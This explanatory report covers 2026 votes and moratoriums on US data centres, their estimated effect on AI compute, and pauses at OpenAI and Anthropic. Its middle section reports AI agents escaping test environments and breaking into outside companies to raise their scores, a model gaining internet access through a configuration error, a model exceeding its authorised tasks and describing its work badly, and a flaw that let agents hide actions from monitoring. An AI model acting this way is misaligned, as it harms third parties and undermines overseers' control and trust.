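Some governors then acted without their legislatures. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a temporary ban on building large data centres in July. In Texas, the largest market for planned data centres, the grid operator ERCOT stopped approving large new connections in August. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing data centre permits in September on Governor Greg Abbott's orders.

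Abbott lost re-election in November, and the regulator resumed its reviews on 17 November. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium from 19 January 2027 until the state legislature passes protections. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) says that ERCOT was to continue its own pause while awaiting an audit report due by 10 December and a meeting of the state utility regulator a week later.

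### What voters decided in November

Voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). This is the best available tally. It was published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, which breaks the measures down by type. County election boards still had to certify the results. News reports give different counts of the votes that went against data centres. El Cronista, which carried a Financial Times article, gives 38, and Fox 2 Detroit gives 44. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported the next morning that restrictions had won in 33 of the 45 measures on a consultancy's list, with some votes still uncounted.

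| Result | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved other limits, such as a required public vote on large projects | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps towards a data centre | 6 |
| Rejected a limit (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

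Only half of the 40 results that went against data centres banned or paused construction, and nine had no legal force. Many of the bans apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts.

Across these measures, 77% of voters opposed data centres, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Votes were usually held in towns where opponents had already organised, so this figure doesn't measure national opinion. Residents had put 31 of the 38 measures counted in September on the ballot by petition (Montminy, *Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Supporters of a statewide ban in Ohio failed to collect enough signatures and now hope for a vote in November 2027.

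By 13 November 2026, voters had sided with limits on data centres in 46 of the year's 47 votes. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) lists four more for December. Clarksville, Arkansas, was to vote on the financing of two projects; Hollis, Maine, on a 180-day moratorium; and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts.

The governors' elections may matter more, since a governor can affect a whole state. Besides Hinojosa, the incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio have endorsed moratoriums, according to the advocacy outlet Truthout. But Rystad Energy, a research firm, says most winning candidates campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs, which would let construction continue at a higher price.

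### How companies responded

Mint reports that Meta announced a $1 billion fund in August 2026 for communities near its data centres, after giving about $94 million through an earlier programme. OpenAI promised $80 million to the area around a planned site near Savannah, Georgia, and held an open house. These sums are small for companies of this size. Meta's fund is less than 1% of the $145 billion it might spend on capital projects in 2026.

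More than 200 companies have also joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a White House initiative, promising to pay for the power their data centres need and stop raising their neighbours' electricity bills. The pledge is not binding, but many utilities now impose similar terms by contract. From January 2027, Virginia will require large new customers to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt as security. A data centre of one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, could have to put up $1.5 billion before it earns anything.

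Secrecy also angered residents. Many people in Gilroy, California, learned of a $2 billion Amazon data centre only after construction started. Microsoft said in March that it would no longer use nondisclosure agreements with local governments, and OpenAI and Amazon made similar promises. Dropping these agreements gives residents more time to respond, so it may increase opposition in some towns even if it reduces resentment in others.

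Some developers generate their own electricity, usually from gas, so they don't have to wait for the grid. Rystad expects about half of Texas's planned capacity to use at least some on-site power. But an on-site plant may still need a state permit, and the autumn pause in Texas applied even to data centres that weren't waiting for a grid connection.

Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* says OpenAI and Anthropic want smaller sites, of 20 to 30 megawatts, because their larger ones face delays. A 20-megawatt site would fall outside many of the new bans, but a developer would need 50 of them to match the capacity of a single one-gigawatt site.

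Companies have made concessions, but they have also opposed restrictions. Ben Green, a public policy researcher at the University of Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that companies present themselves as good neighbours while fighting moratorium bills. It is too early to say whether offering communities money will win many people over. Donald Trump claimed shortly before the elections that data centres become "extremely popular" once a community gets a financial deal, but Truthout notes he gave no evidence.

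### How much capacity did opponents stop?

Data Center Watch's totals combine projects that opponents stopped with projects they only delayed, so a $5 billion data centre that opens three months late can add as much as one that is never built. The totals also rely on announced values, and companies announce many projects they may never build. In the Netherlands, for example, data centres account for a third of the 15 gigawatts waiting for grid connections, but most of the requests only reserve a place in the queue, according to IO+'s *Funding data centers is drying up, electricity demand skyrockets* (2026).

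Opposition does stop some projects. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that Monterey Park, California, voted 86% to 14% to ban data centres, blocking at least one that was almost ready to build. But the developer might build the same capacity elsewhere, in which case the ban would barely slow AI, even though the neighbours got everything they wanted.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, tried to measure the effect by comparing more than 400 local restrictions, proposed and enacted, with its records of individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that projects with about 21 gigawatts of capacity were in areas with a moratorium, but that the moratoriums were likely to delay only three of them, totalling about 2.3 gigawatts. New York's pause accounted for 0.8 gigawatts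 of that. SemiAnalysis expected American data centres to add 38 gigawatts in 2027 and said this forecast had barely changed in a year.

A moratorium usually stops officials from accepting new applications, so it doesn't affect a project that already has its permits. It may also expire before a developer needs approval, or not cover the developer's site. Michigan had 45 moratoriums, but they affected almost none of the capacity planned there. The moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, didn't apply to SpaceX's proposed data centre because the city had removed the site from its limits. By contrast, a township in Pennsylvania adopted a pause before the developer NorthPoint filed its application, which pushed local approval into 2027.

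The November votes also won't stop most projects that are already under construction or have permits, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that state law often protects approvals a developer already holds, and that new limits may make existing data centres more valuable by reducing competition. A large AI company that secured its sites early could therefore benefit from the new limits.

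SemiAnalysis's audit is better evidence about delay than Data Center Watch's dollar totals, because SemiAnalysis checked whether a restriction changes a project's completion date. However, SemiAnalysis left out the Texas permit pause and could not count projects that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. Archie Hall of The Economist, quoted in Tom's Hardware, considers this deterrence the larger risk, but guesses that it will mostly affect where companies build.

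### What is at risk in 2028

Opposition has more time to affect data centres due in 2028 than those due in 2027. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, published by SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) write that about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states is already under construction. They expect another 62.2 gigawatts nationally in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. They call a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest single risk.

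Analysts claim that about 60% of the data centre capacity planned for 2028 is at risk. That figure is believable if "at risk" means that builders have not started the projects, but much too high if it means that opponents will stop them.

Rystad's figures show how easily the two can be confused. Companies have announced 300 gigawatts for 2027–2030, and Rystad expects only 121 gigawatts to arrive in that period, so about 60% of the announced capacity will be missing. The gap is largest in the later years:

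| Period | Announced | Expected | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | 109 GW | 72 GW | 34% |
| 2029–30 | 191 GW | 49 GW | 74% |

Much of the missing capacity consists of speculative projects that Rystad had discounted before the elections. Of the planned capacity that Rystad expects to be built, only 16% still needs approval. If Hinojosa's moratorium lasts until new rules take effect in September 2027, Rystad estimates that it would delay about 3 gigawatts. If the pauses last another year, they would delay more than 10 gigawatts and leave the country with about 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177. At the rate Rystad expects for 2029 and 2030, builders would add those 7 gigawatts in about three and a half months.

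SemiAnalysis expects much faster construction than Rystad, with about 100 gigawatts across 2027 and 2028, although the two firms may count capacity differently. If SemiAnalysis is right, more projects will still need permits in 2027, so a long freeze in several states would do more damage.

### From missing capacity to lost time

Suppose AI computing capacity doubles every year. If a fraction *s* of the planned capacity is missing on a given date, the delay is

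delay in months = 12 × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*))

A developer that falls 20% short of its planned capacity is about four months behind, because the original plan would have reached that level about four months earlier. A 60% shortfall puts the developer about sixteen months behind.

These delays are for a shortfall in total capacity, but opponents mostly block new buildings. For example, if capacity is planned to rise from 50 to 100 gigawatts over a year and opponents stop 60% of the new construction, builders add 20 gigawatts instead of 50. The total is then 70 gigawatts, 30% below the plan, and the delay is about six months. Even if all construction stopped for the year, the delay would be twelve months, so one year of blocked construction cannot explain the sixteen-month figure.

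The 2.3 gigawatts of delayed capacity that SemiAnalysis found would be about 6% of the American capacity due in 2027. If total capacity doubled that year, this would leave the total 3% short, a delay of roughly two weeks. Adding Rystad's 3 gigawatts for a new Texas moratorium would lengthen the delay to a little over a month. Both estimates of the delay are probably too high for AI as a whole, since they assume that all the delayed capacity was due in 2027 and ignore data centres in other countries.

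A delay in building data centres should delay AI models by less, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses, and compute doubles, their combined effect grows sixfold a year. A developer would then catch up sooner than it would through growth in compute alone.

| Shortfall in total capacity | Delay in compute | Delay if efficiency also triples yearly |
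|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5 months | 0.2 months |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 0.7 months |
| 20% | 3.9 months | 1.5 months |
| 30% | 6.2 months | 2.4 months |
| 60% | 15.9 months | 6.1 months |

The last column is optimistic because a compute shortage would probably slow efficiency gains too, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. Expensive compute could also push developers towards smaller models and fewer uses, as the research firm GlobalData warns in IT-Online's *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk* (2026).

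A developer can also protect research and training by cutting the compute it uses to serve customers. Suppose it planned to use 40 units for research and training and 60 for customers, but gets only 80. It could keep all 40 for research and training and leave 40 for customers. But customers would face higher prices or tighter limits, and the lost revenue would leave the developer less money for compute later.

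Some capacity can move abroad. Companies that rent out AI computing power contracted 420 megawatts in European data centres in the first half of 2026, nearly five times as much as a year earlier, and two-thirds of the growth was in Scandinavia. This is still tiny compared with American plans, and data centres also face opposition in Europe. Google had to halt work on two in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

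The largest training runs may be harder to protect from opposition. Models can answer customers' questions from small or distant sites that operate independently, but chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, which is easiest on a single large campus. The new bans on large data centres could therefore slow training more than would be expected from the total megawatts they block.

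### What other shortages would have delayed anyway

Many data centres would have been late even if nobody had objected to them. GlobalData reports that building new grid infrastructure can take five to fifteen years, while building a data centre takes one to three. In Europe's main data centre hubs, developers can wait seven to ten years for a grid connection. Electricians and gas turbines are also scarce. Rystad says slow construction will delay nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 beyond its planned year, far more than the moratoriums will.

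A data centre can open only when the building, the power supply and the chips are all ready, so these delays do not simply add up. If a project has to wait until 2029 for its grid connection, a one-year moratorium in 2027 may not delay it further. Likewise, if manufacturers can supply chips for only 30 gigawatts, finishing 38 gigawatts of data centres instead of 36 makes little difference to AI.

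However, chips may not be the tightest limit. A Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week worries that AI companies could end up with more chips than working data centres can hold. If that happens, each blocked data centre will reduce available compute by more than it would if chips were scarce, because the chips for it will already exist.

Opposition can also make the other shortages worse. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline that would have supplied Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Oracle issued a legal notice to protect itself in case the project was late or cancelled. An analyst could attribute any delay or cancellation to a lack of power, even though the regulators' decision caused that lack.

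## Did the incidents of 2026 slow the leading laboratories?

Residents and regulators can slow AI by delaying data centres. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also interrupted some of their own work after models they were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

### The breach and the first pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents escaped the test environment and broke into at least two companies to get a higher score. The companies included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July.

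On 26 August OpenAI published a longer account and admitted that it had missed earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had already been exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own analysis the same day. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July (Fortune, 2026), so it is not an independent check on how the company handled the earlier warnings.

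Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research tasks that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored these tasks one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites two reasons, the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

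OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra six days later. The run was for future versions of Astra, so pausing it did not delay the first version's release. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had delayed other parts of that version's development and release by several weeks.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported that the systems belonged to three organisations. On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

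### Staff and executives ask for a slower pace

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter soon had more than 1,290 signatories. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports.

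The signatories argued that no company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but they did not ask for a pause. OpenAI endorsed the effort but expected it to be needed "at some point in the future". The breach may have encouraged people to sign, but the letter was about AI systems that do AI research rather than about keeping agents inside a test.

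In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI threatened humanity. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

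In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's breach. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry. Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on 29 September covering internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. By early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan.

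### A second pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause was broader than the summer one. Press Trust of India reported that it covered training, evaluation and any use of tools by the company's most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. It also cut off the models' internet access before it restarted training. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October.

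On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised tasks and how it reported its work to users.

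Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after cancelling GPT-6.1. OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If GPT-6.1 would have come out in October, its cancellation made customers wait between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an update.

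### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. He said the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

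Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also decided not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay.

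*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches column, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. That is a fair criticism of how the company reports its pauses. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could bring legal penalties, so the column accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

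### Why did the companies stop?

Each decision could have come from the company's own test results, fear of lawsuits or regulation, or public pressure. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

| Decision | Own findings | Lawsuits or regulation | Public pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summer pauses | Strong evidence: the breach and tests of Astra | Plausible, but no direct evidence | Plausible, since publicity began almost at once |
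| Anthropic's summer pauses | Probable: breaches in its own tests | Plausible, but no direct evidence | Plausible, since OpenAI's breach was already news |
| OpenAI's September pause | Strong evidence: a model had reached the internet | Little evidence | Little evidence, since it began before the news reports |
| GPT-6.1 cancelled | Strong evidence: weak test results | Possible, since the accord came a day later | Probable, since Altman had just endorsed slowing down |
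| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | No incident, but existing safeguards fell short of a new standard | Possible, since Amodei was asking for similar laws | Probable, including from staff |

The order of events is clearest for OpenAI's September pause. Counting back 11 days from 1 October puts its start on 20 September, the same day the agent got online by OpenAI's account. News of the pause appeared five days later. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, but OpenAI disclosed those incidents after 20 September. If OpenAI's dates are right, public reaction to those incidents could not have started the pause.

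The order of events in the summer is less useful as evidence, because OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach within about a day of discovering it and must have known that publicity was coming. Its posts of 18 August and 1 September did not mention lawsuits or government inquiries, though a company worried about lawsuits would have good reason not to say so in writing. OpenAI had much to worry about, since by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

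Hawley's inquiry opened after the summer pauses had ended, so it cannot have caused them. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry could have contributed, since Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the breach, but there is no evidence that it did.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1, since a business would not want to pay for an agent that goes beyond its instructions and then describes its work badly. Altman's recent promises would have made a release more embarrassing, but OpenAI might have held the model back even without them.

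Anthropic's delay is the decision least explained by the company's own test results. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. According to the article in Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Employees like these are hard to replace, so Anthropic has reason to listen to them. Amodei has also described how hiring can put pressure on rivals. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and says those companies often then take more interest in those practices.

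Researchers had less influence in Google's dispute over its Pentagon contract. One difference is that Anthropic's chief executive already agreed with much of what the worried employees wanted.

### What works against a longer slowdown

Several executives wanted a slower pace but were unwilling to slow down much on their own. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. Suppose a laboratory's gains are as follows:

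| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pauses | 3 | 1 |
| Laboratory continues | 4 | 2 |

A laboratory gets one more point by continuing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. But if both continue, each gets 2 points instead of the 3 each would get if both paused. If continuing would also expose the laboratory to a breach or lawsuit that would take away more than one point, it does better to pause even if its rival continues.

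This would explain why OpenAI paused alone to repair its research systems, while executives asked governments to organise any longer pause. By AI Impacts' standard for resisted temptations, pausing for a repair that protects the company itself hardly counts as restraint.

In February 2026, before the breach, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that the new policy requires a pause only if Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic's November delay went further than the policy required. But six weeks is short enough that Anthropic may not lose its position.

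The US government opposed a slowdown. Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", and a few days later, on the day he signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle" AI. His adviser David Sacks called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies could afford to comply with such rules but small ones could not.

Some executives disagreed with Amodei too. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement, but not that its competitors will do the same. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed, according to UA.News. Nvidia sells chips used to train AI models, so fewer large training runs could reduce its orders.

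Fear of competition law also discourages a pause. Companies that agreed privately to slow down might break that law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether companies could legally make such an agreement.

Investors' reaction is harder to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. However, funds that track the MSCI share indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. At least they did not treat it as a disaster. OpenAI put off its own share listing until 2027 while it continued its safety work.

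The forecaster Eli Lifland criticises Amodei for asking too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that making superintelligent AI safe would need many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next one. If Lifland is right, even a law requiring that wait would be far too weak.

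### More security and more outsiders

The incidents did change how the companies develop AI. OpenAI used to monitor only its riskiest training and internal use. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

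The models changed as well. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. These are the company's own figures. But less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI held back the next version, partly because it did not stay within its authorised tasks well enough.

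Some of this would probably have happened without the breach. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, and Astra's cyber capabilities would have required stronger safeguards anyway. But the test based on the breach would not have existed, and OpenAI would have had less reason to search its older records for other incidents.

Outside evaluators also gained more access. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. The evaluators could give advice and publish findings, but could not stop a training run.

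### How much time did the companies lose?

A two-week pause need not delay the next model by two weeks, because staff can do other work. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, while the company's largest planned run was still on hold. More experiments do not necessarily mean more discoveries, though, and small experiments may not replace what researchers would have learned from a large run. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

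The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown through September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above Epoch AI's trend of about 14.

But the summer pauses would hardly show in the index. It rises 14 points a year, so a two-week delay would lower it by about half a point and a six-week delay by about 1.6 points. The score of a single older model differs by 0.4 points between two editions of Epoch AI's tables. The data also run only through September, too early to reflect OpenAI's second pause or Anthropic's delay.

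OpenAI's new monitoring could eventually cause a longer delay than its pauses. The company estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much compute as running them. With a fixed number of chips, the monitored models would get 1/1.2, or 83%, of the compute they had before. On the same assumptions as for missing data centres, that is a delay of about three months, or about five weeks if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year. Both figures are too high for OpenAI as a whole, because it also uses chips for work that doesn't need this monitoring.

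AI companies were also speeding up for other reasons. In the autumn METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that speed, a year with a complete six-week stop would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed.

OpenAI's pauses probably slowed AI development as a whole a little, perhaps by a few weeks, because several leading companies were delaying work around the same time. But rivals kept releasing products. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

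So far, the incidents have affected the direction of development more than its pace. Anthropic's delay could still change that. UA.News cites a Yahoo Finance estimate that the effects might appear in the second half of 2027 if the delay continues past January. But if OpenAI and Google keep training during the delay, they may take the lead.

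## How should forecasts of AI progress allow for public reaction?

The pauses and delays of 2026 set the leading AI companies back by only weeks. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to decide whether larger public reactions are coming. People who study AI risk have argued about this for a decade, and enough has now happened to check some of their predictions.

### Will people react in time?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that there is "no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky cited an experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Most people who sat there alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone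 knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expected that no event would serve this purpose for AGI. Some leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it, and he thought that would be too late.

His view of the public followed from how he expected AI to arrive. In a 2011 debate he described "a brain in a box in a basement", a program that a small team builds and that then improves itself within weeks or hours. The public would not know about such a project, so it could not react.

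That scenario now looks very unlikely. Developers sell frontier models to millions of people and train them in data centres that towns vote on. In 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction, and in 2026 more than 1,290 employees of AI companies asked for ways to control the pace of AI development. Worrying about AI has become respectable. But Yudkowsky's alarm also had to produce agreement that people must act now, and the events of 2026 did not produce it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several chief executives endorsed a slower pace, while Mark Zuckerberg and Donald Trump opposed one.

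The researcher Stefan Schubert warned in 2016 about the opposite mistake, the tendency to assume that people will walk into a disaster without trying to avoid it. He called this "sleepwalk bias". One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to change it. Another is that people confuse warnings with predictions. They drop the condition from "this will happen unless we act", which makes the forecast too pessimistic if people do act. One of his examples is the Y2K problem. Many computers stored years as two digits, and people feared they would fail on 1 January 2000, but programmers repaired the important systems in time.

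Readers replied to Schubert with examples of disasters that happened despite clear warnings, such as the collapse of major fisheries. One pointed out that only a representative sample of past warnings could show which mistake is more common. Schubert claimed only that the bias is one reason to be less pessimistic, though other reasons might outweigh it.

He later applied the idea to a scenario by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which a virus designed with AI kills about 1,000 people and the public forgets it as quickly as it would an oil spill. Schubert expected much more alarm, since the harm would come from a poorly understood technology that keeps growing more powerful. The Hugging Face breach supports his view, since it killed nobody but still led to pauses at two companies and a Senate inquiry. However, Congress had passed no new law in response by early December. Forecasters can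 also overestimate public concern, as the AI Futures Project did in its scenario for 2026.

### From concern to restriction

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that public anger could do more to slow AI than formal regulation. He was answering a contest question about the chance that someone would develop AGI by January 2043. In his view, most forecasters worried about technical difficulty and assumed that money and staff would keep growing. He thought moral stigma could cut these off. People who regard an activity as evil also avoid those who take part in it and anyone who does business with the participants, so the stigma would spread from AI researchers to their investors, suppliers and landlords. Laws would follow, as bans on chemical weapons followed public horror at their use in the First World War.

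| What stigma would affect | What Miller thought could happen | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Researchers leave for more respectable fields | Some resignations, several over one military contract |
| Funding | Investors avoid AI as some avoid tobacco | Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion |
| Suppliers | Businesses refuse to serve AI companies | Suppliers still invest in AI, but many towns refuse data centres |
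| Legal permission | Governments agree to restrict or ban AGI research | Laws restrict some uses, but no major power bans frontier training |

Miller correctly expected sexual uses of AI to be one trigger of outrage, and the scandal over Grok's sexual pictures helped to produce a ban in European law. However, the ban covers such pictures and does not restrict AI research. Towns that refuse data centres are the closest parallel to the supplier boycott he described, although their residents complain mainly about local effects.

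Miller's argument depends on disgust spreading from particular uses of AI to everyone who works on it, and so far this has hardly happened. One reason may be that many people use chatbots, and few want to condemn something they do themselves. Widespread use may not protect the industry forever, since smoking became disreputable while hundreds of millions of people still smoked. Miller also expected mass unemployment to provoke a backlash between about 2028 and 2043, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

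Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *The future of AI is already written*, expected a calmer process. In 2023 he predicted that governments would tighten regulation as AI became more capable and people grew more afraid of losing control of it. He reasoned that people think ahead and often listen to experts, and that gradual progress would give them time to study each model's failures. He gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt sensible rules for detecting deception by the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a simulation, or to use a second model as a lie detector.

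Federal policy has since moved the other way. In January 2025 Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety, which was one of the signs that had encouraged Barnett. AI became far more capable over the next two years, but the accord Trump signed with six companies in September 2026 is voluntary. California has come closer to Barnett's prediction. Since January 2026 its law on frontier AI has required developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, though it does not require the kinds of tests he described. His forecast still has eight years to run, and a different president or a worse accident could change federal policy quickly.

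Barnett worried more about bad rules than about a lack of them. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to break a digital lock even if no unlawful copying followed. Forecasters should therefore ask what a law would restrict as well as whether it will pass, because a strict but badly aimed law could inconvenience developers without delaying frontier models.

### Will a reaction still work when it comes?

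*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, examines how AI might progress from AGI to superintelligence, meaning systems more capable than large organisations of people. It lists deliberate slowdown as one of seven possible bottlenecks, along with shortages of data and other resources. It also describes how accidents, public opinion and regulation affect one another. An accident can turn the public against AI, which can lead to stricter rules and greater legal liability. A company might then know how to train a larger model but be unable to do so legally or profitably.

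The main force against a slowdown is rivalry between countries, which Allan Dafoe, one of the paper's authors, has long emphasised. Genewein and colleagues leave open which force will prove stronger.

Their figures do allow an estimate of the effect of one kind of backlash. Each year, computer hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in it grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency triples. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), counting better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If public hostility stopped investment from growing but changed nothing else, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year. A thousandfold increase would take about 4.6 years instead of 2.9. The real delay would probably be longer, since efficiency gains also depend on compute.

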